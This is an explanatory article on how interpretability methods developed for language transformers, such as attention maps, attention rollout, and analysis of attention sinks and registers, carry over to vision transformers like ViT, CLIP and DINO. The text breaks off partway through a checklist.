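# How methods for analysing language transformers carry over to vision transformers

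## How language and vision transformers are alike and where they differ

A transformer is a neural network that turns each item in a sequence into a vector, updates the vectors together layer by layer, and then converts them into an output with a final linear map. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 apply it to pieces of text. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch the way a language model treats a word.

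The intermediate vectors, called hidden states, are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to find out what information they hold and how the network uses it. Their methods for transformers come mostly from work on language models. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, described ViTs as operating almost identically to language transformers. The same analysis code sometimes works on both, but some methods depend on something that image models lack, such as a list of words.

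### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It stores one learned vector for every vocabulary entry, looks up the vector of each token, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Call the result $x_i^0$ for token $i$. A stack of $L$ blocks with the same layout then processes the sequence. Each block contains an attention layer, made of several heads that work in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after $L$ blocks with $H$ heads each

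$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}\Big),$$

where $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ of block $\ell$ adds to token $i$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP of that block adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. A good deal follows from its being a sum. One can ask how much each term contributed to the final vector. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. And early and late layers write into the same space, which is why anyone would think of decoding an early hidden state with a tool made for the last one.

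An attention head moves information between tokens. For every token it computes three short vectors by linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values with those weights:

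$$A_{ij}^{h} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad a_i^{h} = \sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, \tilde{x}_j .$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is a normalised copy of token $j$'s current vector, $W_V^h$ produces the value and $W_O^h$ maps it back to the width of the stream. Vaswani and colleagues joined the results of all heads end to end and multiplied them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum of separate contributions, one per head. They also stressed that a head does two separable things. The weights $A^h$ determine which tokens it reads from, and the product $W_O^h W_V^h$ determines what it copies from them. A picture of the attention weights therefore doesn't show what the head copies.

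The MLP moves nothing between tokens. It takes one token's vector, expands it (usually to four times the width), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back:

$$m_i = W_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\, \tilde{x}_i).$$

GELU is a smooth function that lets positive entries through and suppresses most negative ones.

Language models and image classifiers both end with an output matrix. In a language model, it has one row per vocabulary entry, and the dot product of a row with a final hidden state is that entry's score, or logit. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities. In an image classifier, the matrix has one row per class.

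LayerNorm complicates this sum slightly. It shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies learned adjustments. GPT-2 and the ViT normalise a copy of the stream on its way into each layer, as the tilde above indicates, and leave the stream itself unchanged. The 2017 transformer and BERT normalise the stream itself after every addition, so for BERT the equation holds only up to a rescaling at each step. GPT-2 and the ViT apply one more LayerNorm before the output matrix, so even in these models the effect of one term on a logit depends on the size of the whole sum.

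### GPT, BERT and the ViT

In a GPT-style model, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight. The model is trained to predict the next token at every position, so a text of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand predictions, and the output matrix is applied to every final hidden state.

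BERT has no causal mask, so every token can attend to all the others. This rules out training by next-word prediction, because the model could indirectly access the word it has to predict. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals. They also put an extra token, [CLS], which doesn't represent a word, at the start of every input. When BERT is fine-tuned to classify sentences, the final hidden state of [CLS] serves as a summary of the sequence.

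Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues modelled the ViT on BERT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the [CLS] token from BERT, left attention unmasked, and copied BERT's dimensions for their Base and Large models. BERT-base and ViT-Base both have 12 blocks, 12 heads per block and vectors of width 768. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and ViT-Base has 86 million. BERT's vocabulary table, which has 30,000 entries of width 768, accounts for 23 million of the difference.

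A ViT resembles BERT more than GPT in how information flows and where the output is read. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes BERT and ViT together, as encoder stacks that collect a summary in [CLS]. However, *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes vision and language transformers as sharing a "decoder-only" architecture, a term that normally refers to the masked attention of GPT and does not fit the standard ViT. A ViT does differ from BERT in some respects. It has LayerNorm in the same place as GPT-2, and a ViT classifier is not trained to predict anything at its patch positions, whereas BERT is trained to predict words at ordinary token positions. The BERT literature is the best first place to look for the text version of a ViT experiment, but GPT-2 is the better guide for methods that rely on an intact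 residual stream.

### ViT-B/16 in numbers

The name ViT-B/16 means the Base size with patches 16 pixels on a side. The model flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies it by one learned matrix, which gives the patch token its starting vector. It then puts [CLS] in front and adds a learned position vector to every token. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the shapes are these:

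| Object | Shape | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One flattened patch | 768 | 16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours |
| Patch tokens | 196 | (224 / 16)² = 14 × 14 |
| All tokens | 197 | 196 + [CLS] |
| Hidden states after any block | 197 × 768 | one row per token |
| Queries, keys or values of one head | 197 × 64 | 768 / 12 heads |
| Attention weights of one head | 197 × 197 | every token to every token |
| Expanded layer inside one MLP | 197 × 3,072 | 4 × 768 |
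| Output matrix for ImageNet | 1,000 × 768 | one row per class |

A flattened patch and a hidden state both have 768 entries, but only by coincidence. Ignoring bias terms, the final [CLS] vector is the sum of 157 vectors: its starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

Two details of the original training recipe can cause mistakes in an analysis. First, Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually fine-tuned at 384 by 384 pixels, where the same model has 577 tokens and stretched position vectors. Second, their classification head was a small MLP during pre-training and a single linear layer on the final [CLS] state after fine-tuning, so only the fine-tuned version has an output matrix in the sense used above.

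Patch size, which has no real counterpart in text, also matters because it changes the number of tokens. The sequence shrinks to 50 tokens with 32-pixel patches and grows to 785 with 8-pixel patches. At 785 tokens, each head has about sixteen times as many attention weights as in ViT-B/16.

### Classifiers, CLIP and DINO

The architecture leaves open what the network learns to output, and three training schemes account for most of the ViTs that researchers take apart.

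The supervised ViT classifier learns from labelled images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on up to 303 million of them, then fine-tuned on smaller datasets, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The classifier's output matrix has a vector for each named class, so of all the ViTs, its internals can be read most like a language model's.

To train CLIP on images and their captions, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training compares all $N \times N$ combinations of image and text, raising the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowering that of the rest. CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs give about a billion comparisons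 per step. CLIP's ViT also has an extra LayerNorm before its first block, which code written for the plain ViT may omit.

DINO learns from images without labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, fed different crops of the same image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both outputs come from a projection head attached to [CLS], and later uses of the model leave that head out. With no further training of the network, a nearest-neighbour search on a small DINO model's features classifies 78.3% of ImageNet images correctly.

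### The differences that decide whether a method transfers

**Patches have no vocabulary.** A GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000 known items. An analyst can list them all and, for a small enough model, tabulate what each does. Elhage and colleagues did this by multiplying a language model's embedding and unembedding matrices, which gave a table of every token against every possible next token. No such table can be made for patches, because a patch is a point in a continuous space of 768 pixel values. It is also harder to name what a patch contains. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Words are ambiguous too, but analysts can at least agree on which word the model was given.

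**A ViT takes in pixels and outputs classes.** A language model's input and output are both words, and many language models use the same matrix, transposed, at both ends. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) argued that the input space therefore stays meaningful through all the layers of a language model, but has no role in a ViT's later projections. They therefore interpreted only what layers write, in terms of classes, and left open what patterns the layers respond to. The contrast is not absolute, because even a language model's output matrix need not be the inverse of its input matrix, as Elhage and colleagues warned. Still, text provides a common set of names for a language model's inputs and outputs, and a ViT's 1,000 class names are a much more limited set.

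**ViT classifiers often predict from one token, [CLS].** Training applies the output matrix only to the final [CLS] state, not to the other 196 final states of ViT-B/16, which belong to the image patches. These final patch states don't affect the prediction, because [CLS] attends to the patch tokens as they enter the last block, before that block updates them. Training therefore doesn't prepare patch tokens to be projected onto the classes, although Vilas and colleagues found that doing so gives meaningful results. Some ViTs average all patch tokens instead of using [CLS]. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found the two designs equally accurate once they had tuned the learning rate for each, so you can't tell from a downloaded model's accuracy which design it uses.

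The hidden states of [CLS] and the patch tokens also differ. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the vector that bypasses each layer with the size of the layer's update. In the first half of the network, [CLS] changed relatively little while the patch tokens received large updates, and the reverse held in the second half. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the LayerNorm before attention pushes the cosine similarity between [CLS] and patch tokens close to zero, and below zero in some models. Any statistic or probe that uses all 197 tokens therefore mixes two kinds of token, 196 patches and one [CLS].

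Attention in a ViT runs in both directions, so after a single block any patch token may hold information from anywhere in the image. In GPT-2, the hidden state of the fifth token cannot contain anything about the sixth, so the analyst knows that information only moves forward through the text. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each ViT head gathers information and found that some heads in the lowest layers already cover most of the image, while others stay close to their own patch. Concepts that depend on token order have to be redefined or dropped for ViTs. Joseph pointed to induction heads, which in language models find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. It is unclear what would count as an induction head in an image, where patches have no "earlier" or "after". BERT has the same problem because it also attends in both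 directions, so the difference is more between causal and bidirectional models than between text and images.

Position still matters in a ViT, but only modestly. The position vectors start with no information about the grid of patches, and during training, patches in the same row or column come to have similar position vectors. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position vectors, accuracy in a test with five labelled images per class fell from 64.2% to 61.4%.

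**Neighbouring patches hold similar information.** In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied BERT's fill-in-the-blank training to images and found that it worked well with 75% of the patches hidden, compared with 15% of the tokens in BERT. Their model could produce plausible pictures from 39 of 196 patches. They attributed the difference to information density. People write sentences to convey meaning, so text is dense with information, whereas a missing patch can often be guessed from the patches beside it. This probably means that deleting one patch token changes little even where its content matters, since its neighbours supply nearly the same information. It also suggests that 196 patch states from one image hold less independent evidence than 196 word states. However, the masking result concerns pixels. Attention can give two similar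 patches quite different hidden states, so the redundancy of those states has to be measured separately.

The spatial layout also has an advantage for analysis. Raghu and colleagues found that a ViT's final patch tokens still resemble the image content at their own location more than content elsewhere, although how clearly they do so depends on how the model reads out the image's class. Researchers can therefore plot per-token results over the image as a map. They need to check these maps against the image, but the architecture does not make the maps inherently meaningless.

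Many methods for analysing language transformers measure how much a component raises the logit, or score, of a particular word. In a supervised ViT, the analyst can use the logit of a class instead, but CLIP and DINO have no class layer. CLIP's last projection maps into a space whose dimensions have no labels. The analyst can build an output matrix for it by encoding phrases such as class names with the text encoder and using the resulting vectors as rows, but the findings then depend on the phrases chosen. DINO has no text encoder, so the analyst must either train a classifier on top, which adds a component the original model didn't have, or replace the logit with another measure, such as a distance between hidden states.

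### Why language models came first

Researchers tried tracing computations through individual parts of vision models before they tried it on language transformers. Elhage and colleagues noted that the Distill Circuits thread had tried to reverse-engineer vision models, and that nothing comparable had been done for transformers. Those vision models were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and have no attention heads.

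Language transformers were easier to study than vision transformers because they produce an output that anyone can read at every position. They soon had better tools as well. Joseph and colleagues attributed the lag in vision partly to a lack of software and pre-trained weights. They were releasing a toolkit to fill that gap, so they had a reason to favour this explanation, but it is plausible. TransformerLens, a library that exposes the internal vectors of language models, made it easy for researchers to repeat one another's experiments, and vision transformers lacked an equivalent for years.

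Researchers began applying some language-transformer methods to ViTs years later than others. They started with attention analysis in the original 2020 ViT paper, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew maps with attention rollout, a technique that Abnar and Zuidema had published for language transformers that same year. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that test what a hidden state encodes, on ViT layers. In 2023, Vilas and colleagues projected hidden states onto the output classes, and they knew of no earlier attempt to do this with image-classifying ViTs. Methods that break hidden states into sparse parts or trace causes through them are more recent. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the field as "still emerging", and every study it lists on these methods dates from 2025 or 2026.

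## Reading attention maps and finding the tokens that distort them

Attention maps need neither a vocabulary nor a class layer, so they carry over to images with almost no adaptation. Every head in BERT or a ViT produces a table of weights, and an analyst can plot one row of it over a sentence or a picture. Interpreting the bright spots on such a plot is harder, but researchers had worked out part of what they are evidence for in language models before the first ViT appeared. They had also noticed that a few tokens draw heavy attention for reasons that have little to do with their content. In a ViT, these tokens can be patches of blank sky, and they distort the map unless the analyst checks for them.

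### What BERT's heads attend to

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no single word got more than about a tenth. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 49 tokens.

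To see whether any head tracked grammar, they treated each one as a classifier that needs no training. Its prediction for a given word was the other word it attended to most. They scored these predictions on newspaper sentences with hand-labelled grammatical relations, against a baseline that always guesses the word at a fixed distance. No head did well on grammar as a whole, but some did well on particular relations. One linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the baseline. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7%. A third scored 70.4% on nouns that modify other nouns, barely above the 70.2% from always guessing the next word.

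In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention went to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a piece of text. An even spread would have given it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", the head's way of doing nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Attention weights always sum to one, so a head can't set them all to zero. Clark and colleagues doubted another explanation, that [SEP] gathers information about its segment for other tokens to read, because [SEP] itself attends almost only to [SEP]. Gradients were also consistent with the no-op explanation. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] hardly affected BERT's output, so the largest attention weights in BERT are often the least informative.

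### Whether attention explains a prediction

People also use attention maps to say which inputs caused an output, but this use is disputed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested it mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and gradients (0 means no relation, 1 the same order) averaged about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the model attended to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction the same, and shuffling the weights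 at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. This makes alternatives easy to find, because a binary classifier reduces a review of 179 tokens to one number, and many sets of 179 weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether learned attention weights improved the model's results. Replacing them with equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on detecting diabetes from hospital records. Where equal weights work about as well, as on the news articles, the learned weights can't explain much about the model's predictions.

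They then used the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with weights from the trained BiLSTM. It scored 0.503 with adversarial weights, which came from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention. But on a similar task about anaemia, the adversarial weights did just as well as the original ones.

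The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Attention weights hold some information about which words matter, but they rank those words poorly. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the film reviews rose to 0.69. This suggests that the ranking is poor because the encoder mixes words before the attention layer, which weakens the link between each position and its original word. A transformer mixes tokens in every block, so the problem should be worse in a deep one.

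*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concludes that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use a method designed for that, such as gradients. The advice also holds for ViTs when the question is why the model chose a class, but attention weights are still direct evidence of where a head reads from.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to undo the mixing. Their method, attention rollout, follows attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. Let $\bar A^{\ell}$ be the attention table of block $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection through which each token keeps its own vector. Then

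$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}.$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s final state that rollout traces to input token $j$. Each row sums to one.

Take a toy ViT with two blocks and three tokens: [CLS], patch 1 and patch 2. Rows are the tokens that read, and columns the tokens they read from. Suppose the first block's attention, and its version with the identity mixed in, are

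$$\bar A^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second block, [CLS] attends to the three tokens with weights $(0.2, 0.8, 0)$, which become $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. A map of the last block would show patch 1 bright and patch 2 black. The [CLS] row of the rollout is

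$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.4\,(0, 0.6, 0.4) + 0\,(0, 0, 1) = (0.36,\ 0.36,\ 0.28).$$

Patch 2 now gets 0.28. Of this, 0.12 went straight to [CLS] in the first block, and 0.16 reached [CLS] through patch 1.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass from each input to the final token. In the example, it gives 0.6 for all three tokens. Flow tends to blur differences, and it is far slower because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

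They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. As a reference, they blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the predicted probability. The last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this reference, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. On DistilBERT, a compressed BERT fine-tuned to judge sentiment, they used gradients as the reference instead, and the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order. The DistilBERT result should carry more weight for anyone working with a large pretrained model. Rollout improved on raw attention there too, but neither matched the gradients closely enough to be useful.

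Rollout suits a ViT better than it suits GPT. A causal mask leaves early tokens visible to more positions, which biases rollout towards them, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that decoders need a correction. A ViT has no such mask, so it doesn't need the correction. The analyst takes the [CLS] row of $R$, drops its first entry and reshapes the remaining 196 into a 14 by 14 map. *GMAR* (2025), which builds a gradient-driven version for ViTs, multiplies factors of $A + I$ without the halves, which scales the result by $2^L$ without changing the pattern in the map. Swin transformers compute attention inside local windows and merge patches between stages, so the analyst can't simply multiply their attention tables together. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used rollout for a ViT but not for Swin-Tiny.

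The rollout formula omits value vectors, output matrices and MLPs, so it can't show what a head copies or whether two heads cancel each other out. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention propagates, separate from how the hidden states evolve. The fixed weight of one half for the residual connection is also doubtful in a ViT, because Raghu and colleagues' measurements imply that the right proportion differs between [CLS] and patch tokens and changes with depth. Rollout also produces only one map per image, so for a photo of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for both classes.

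### Maps for one class, and maps without labels

Chefer and colleagues, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), made the map depend on the class. They replaced each layer's averaged attention with a weighted version:

$$\hat A^{\ell}_{c} = I + \frac1H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big( \nabla A^{\ell,h} \odot P^{\ell,h} \big)^{+}.$$

Here $\nabla A^{\ell,h}$ is the gradient of class $c$'s logit with respect to each attention weight of head $h$. $P^{\ell,h}$ holds a relevance score for each weight, which comes from a procedure that divides the logit backwards through the network. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. The layers then combine as in rollout. Heads with no bearing on the class drop out of the average, and the cat and the dog get separate maps. The price is that the method needs a class logit, which rules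 out DINO and makes CLIP's maps depend on the chosen phrases. (Gradient maps computed in class space are a different technique, which comes up with the output layer.)

DINO's well-known attention maps use none of these methods. Caron and colleagues plotted the attention from [CLS] in the last block, one head at a time. The bright areas followed the outlines of objects, and different heads often picked out different objects or parts, although the model was trained without labels or outlines. To measure how well the maps matched objects, they kept the patches that held 60% of a head's attention and compared them with hand-drawn object masks from the PASCAL VOC dataset. The overlap, as a share of the combined area, was 45.9% for a small DINO model and 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels.

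Both figures are for the best head, much as Clark and colleagues reported the best head for each grammatical relation. A baseline like their fixed-distance one would be useful here, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and a plain central blob would therefore score above zero. With that reservation, the maps are good evidence that DINO separates objects from backgrounds and that [CLS] reads mainly from the objects, but they can't show how DINO recognises a dog.

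DINOv2 is the successor to DINO, but its attention maps are worse, with isolated bright patches scattered over the background.

### Sinks and massive activations in language models

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2024) had described a similar effect in language models. GPT-style models direct a large share of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. When they trained a model with one extra learned token at the start, that token absorbed the attention instead.

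Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in a few tokens, the same few entries of the hidden state always reach thousands of times the typical size. These tokens are usually the first one or an early delimiter such as a full stop, so they are often the attention sinks as well.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how one leads to the other. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention layers and MLPs separately. The fourth block writes the extreme values, which stay in the residual stream until block 62 adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the extreme values to a single layer in each language model it examines.

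Every attention layer first normalises its input by dividing each token's vector by its length. When a few entries dominate a vector, this makes all the others tiny, so tokens with massive activations come out almost identical. Their keys are then almost constant too, and a head can learn queries that match this one key. The first token is special because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map pushes it towards the direction that triggers the MLP.

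To separate the two phenomena, the same group trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The sink ratio below measures how common sinks are, and perplexity measures prediction error:

| Variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Entry-by-entry squashing instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
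| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The second and third variants have many sinks but only modest activations, while the last has enormous activations and few sinks. A token's norm therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is a sink. The gated variant multiplies the attention output by factors computed from the current hidden state, so the model can reduce a head's output directly. It produces almost no sinks, which strongly supports the "no-op" explanation that Clark and colleagues suggested for BERT.

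### Outlier patches and registers

The explanation for the first token can't carry over to a standard ViT, where every token can attend to all the others. But ViTs also have outliers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens have roughly ten times the norm of the others, and that these tokens cause the bright spots in the attention maps. They found such tokens in OpenCLIP and supervised ViTs too, but not in the original DINO, which explains why its maps look clean.

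The outliers tend to sit in uninformative regions of the image. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that these outliers hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses patches it can spare as working memory. This fits what He and colleagues found about redundancy, because the model loses little by overwriting a patch of sky if the neighbouring patches show the same sky.

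To give the model separate tokens for working memory, they added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the sequence after the patch embedding. They trained the model with these registers and discarded them at the output. The outliers no longer appeared in the patch tokens, and the attention maps became smooth.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a large ViT without labels six times, three with four registers and three with none. ImageNet accuracy, read from [CLS], was 69.3% with registers and 69.4% without. Registers did improve the patch tokens. A linear classifier that labels every patch of an image scored 0.499 with registers and 0.438 without on PASCAL VOC, and 0.187 and 0.166 on ADE20K, a dataset of more varied scenes. Someone who only reads [CLS] may therefore never notice the problem.

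Most analysts can't retrain DINOv2, but Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add registers to a finished model. As Hong and colleagues describe the procedure, the analyst finds the layers where token norms jump, then ranks the neurons by their average activation on the high-norm patches there. The small set of neurons that rank highest are the "register neurons". The analyst then appends an extra token to the sequence and shifts these neurons' activations from the patches to that token, without changing any weights. This reproduced the effect of trained registers in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2. It is also decent evidence that these neurons cause the outliers, since moving their activations moved the outliers. Hong and colleagues object that someone has to choose the layers and settings by hand for each architecture. They were promoting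 an automatic alternative, but the objection matters to anyone with an unusual model.

### Two kinds of sink

An attention map doesn't show whether a sink merely absorbs attention or supplies information. Fesser and colleagues set out to distinguish the two cases. In adaptive NOP, named after the processor instruction that does nothing, a head sends its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In broadcast, the sink has a value vector of ordinary size, and the head adds this same vector to many tokens at once.

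The first diagnostic is the length of the sink's value vector $v_s$ compared with that of other tokens. A short derivation shows why it must be small in a NOP. Suppose every token gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention and the head's output has length at most $\delta$. The other values can contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the longest value vector, so

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

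If the sink token gets 90% of the attention and the head outputs exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longest value vector among the other tokens.

The second diagnostic is the stable rank of the head's update. Stack the vectors that the head adds to all tokens into a matrix $U$ and compute

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2},$$

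the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If every token receives a multiple of the same vector, the result is 1. For a head of ViT-B/16, it could be as high as 64. The two diagnostics overlap more than one would like. When one token takes nearly all the attention, the update is close to rank one automatically, unless the sink's value is so small that the leftovers from other tokens dominate. Most of the discrimination therefore comes from the value vector.

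Fesser and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on tiny transformers trained on tasks that require one mechanism or the other. In the NOP task, tokens that needed no update gave the sink 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting it to zero changed nothing, while replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500. In the broadcast task, replacing the sink's value in the second layer with the one from another input sent that input's content to every token. The diagnostics correctly identified the mechanisms in these tests, where the answer was known, but the tests give little evidence of how often either mechanism occurs in a real model.

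Fesser and colleagues examined attention sinks in pretrained ViTs. In the Large and Giant versions of DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP-L-16, [CLS] is the main sink in early layers, and patch tokens take over in deeper ones. Sinks also vary by head. Some heads in DINOv2 Large have one for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never do. In DINOv2 Giant, sinks in early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while sinks in deeper layers have value vectors of normal length and updates of rank close to one. OpenAI's CLIP Large shows the same split. For OpenCLIP, they report only the shift from [CLS] to patch tokens, so its sinks still need to be classified into these two types.

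Fesser and colleagues tested causal effects with activation patching, which swaps activations between runs. They changed a sink's value, or cut off attention to it, and measured how much the final patch states changed. For NOP sinks, zeroing the value or replacing it with a sink value from another image made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value was disruptive. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value had a large effect, and replacing it with a sink value from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value.

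In the tested heads, the sink broadcasts nearly the same vector for every image, so it works more like a learned constant than a summary of the scene. Outlier patches could still store global information, since their hidden states may hold information that these particular heads don't pass on. But a bright outlier in an attention map is not proof that image-specific information is flowing from it.

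Fesser and colleagues then found that in DINOv2 Giant with four trained registers, the registers take over almost all of the sink attention from [CLS] and the patches. Most of the resulting sinks have tiny values, and a smaller group has normal values with updates of rank close to one, so both mechanisms persist in the registers. This makes sense because registers don't change the softmax, so a head with no useful update to make must still put its attention on some token, which can be a register. The patches are cleaner, but a [CLS] row may now have most of its weight on the four registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image.

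As in language models, gating removes the need for a token that absorbs unneeded attention. In a ViT trained with gates, NOP sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The rise in broadcast sinks held under every definition of a sink that Fesser and colleagues tried, but the fall in NOP sinks did not, because the ungated model had at most 0.02 per image under their strict definition. Each figure comes from a single training run.

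### Checking a map before reading it

The following checks need only one set of forward passes and should come before any claim about a ViT's attention map or average patch state.

1. **Measure token norms.** Run a few hundred images and record the length of every patch token's hidden state after each block. Take it from the residual stream, before the final LayerNorm, which would make the lengths nearly equal. Keep [CLS] and any registers out of the statistics.

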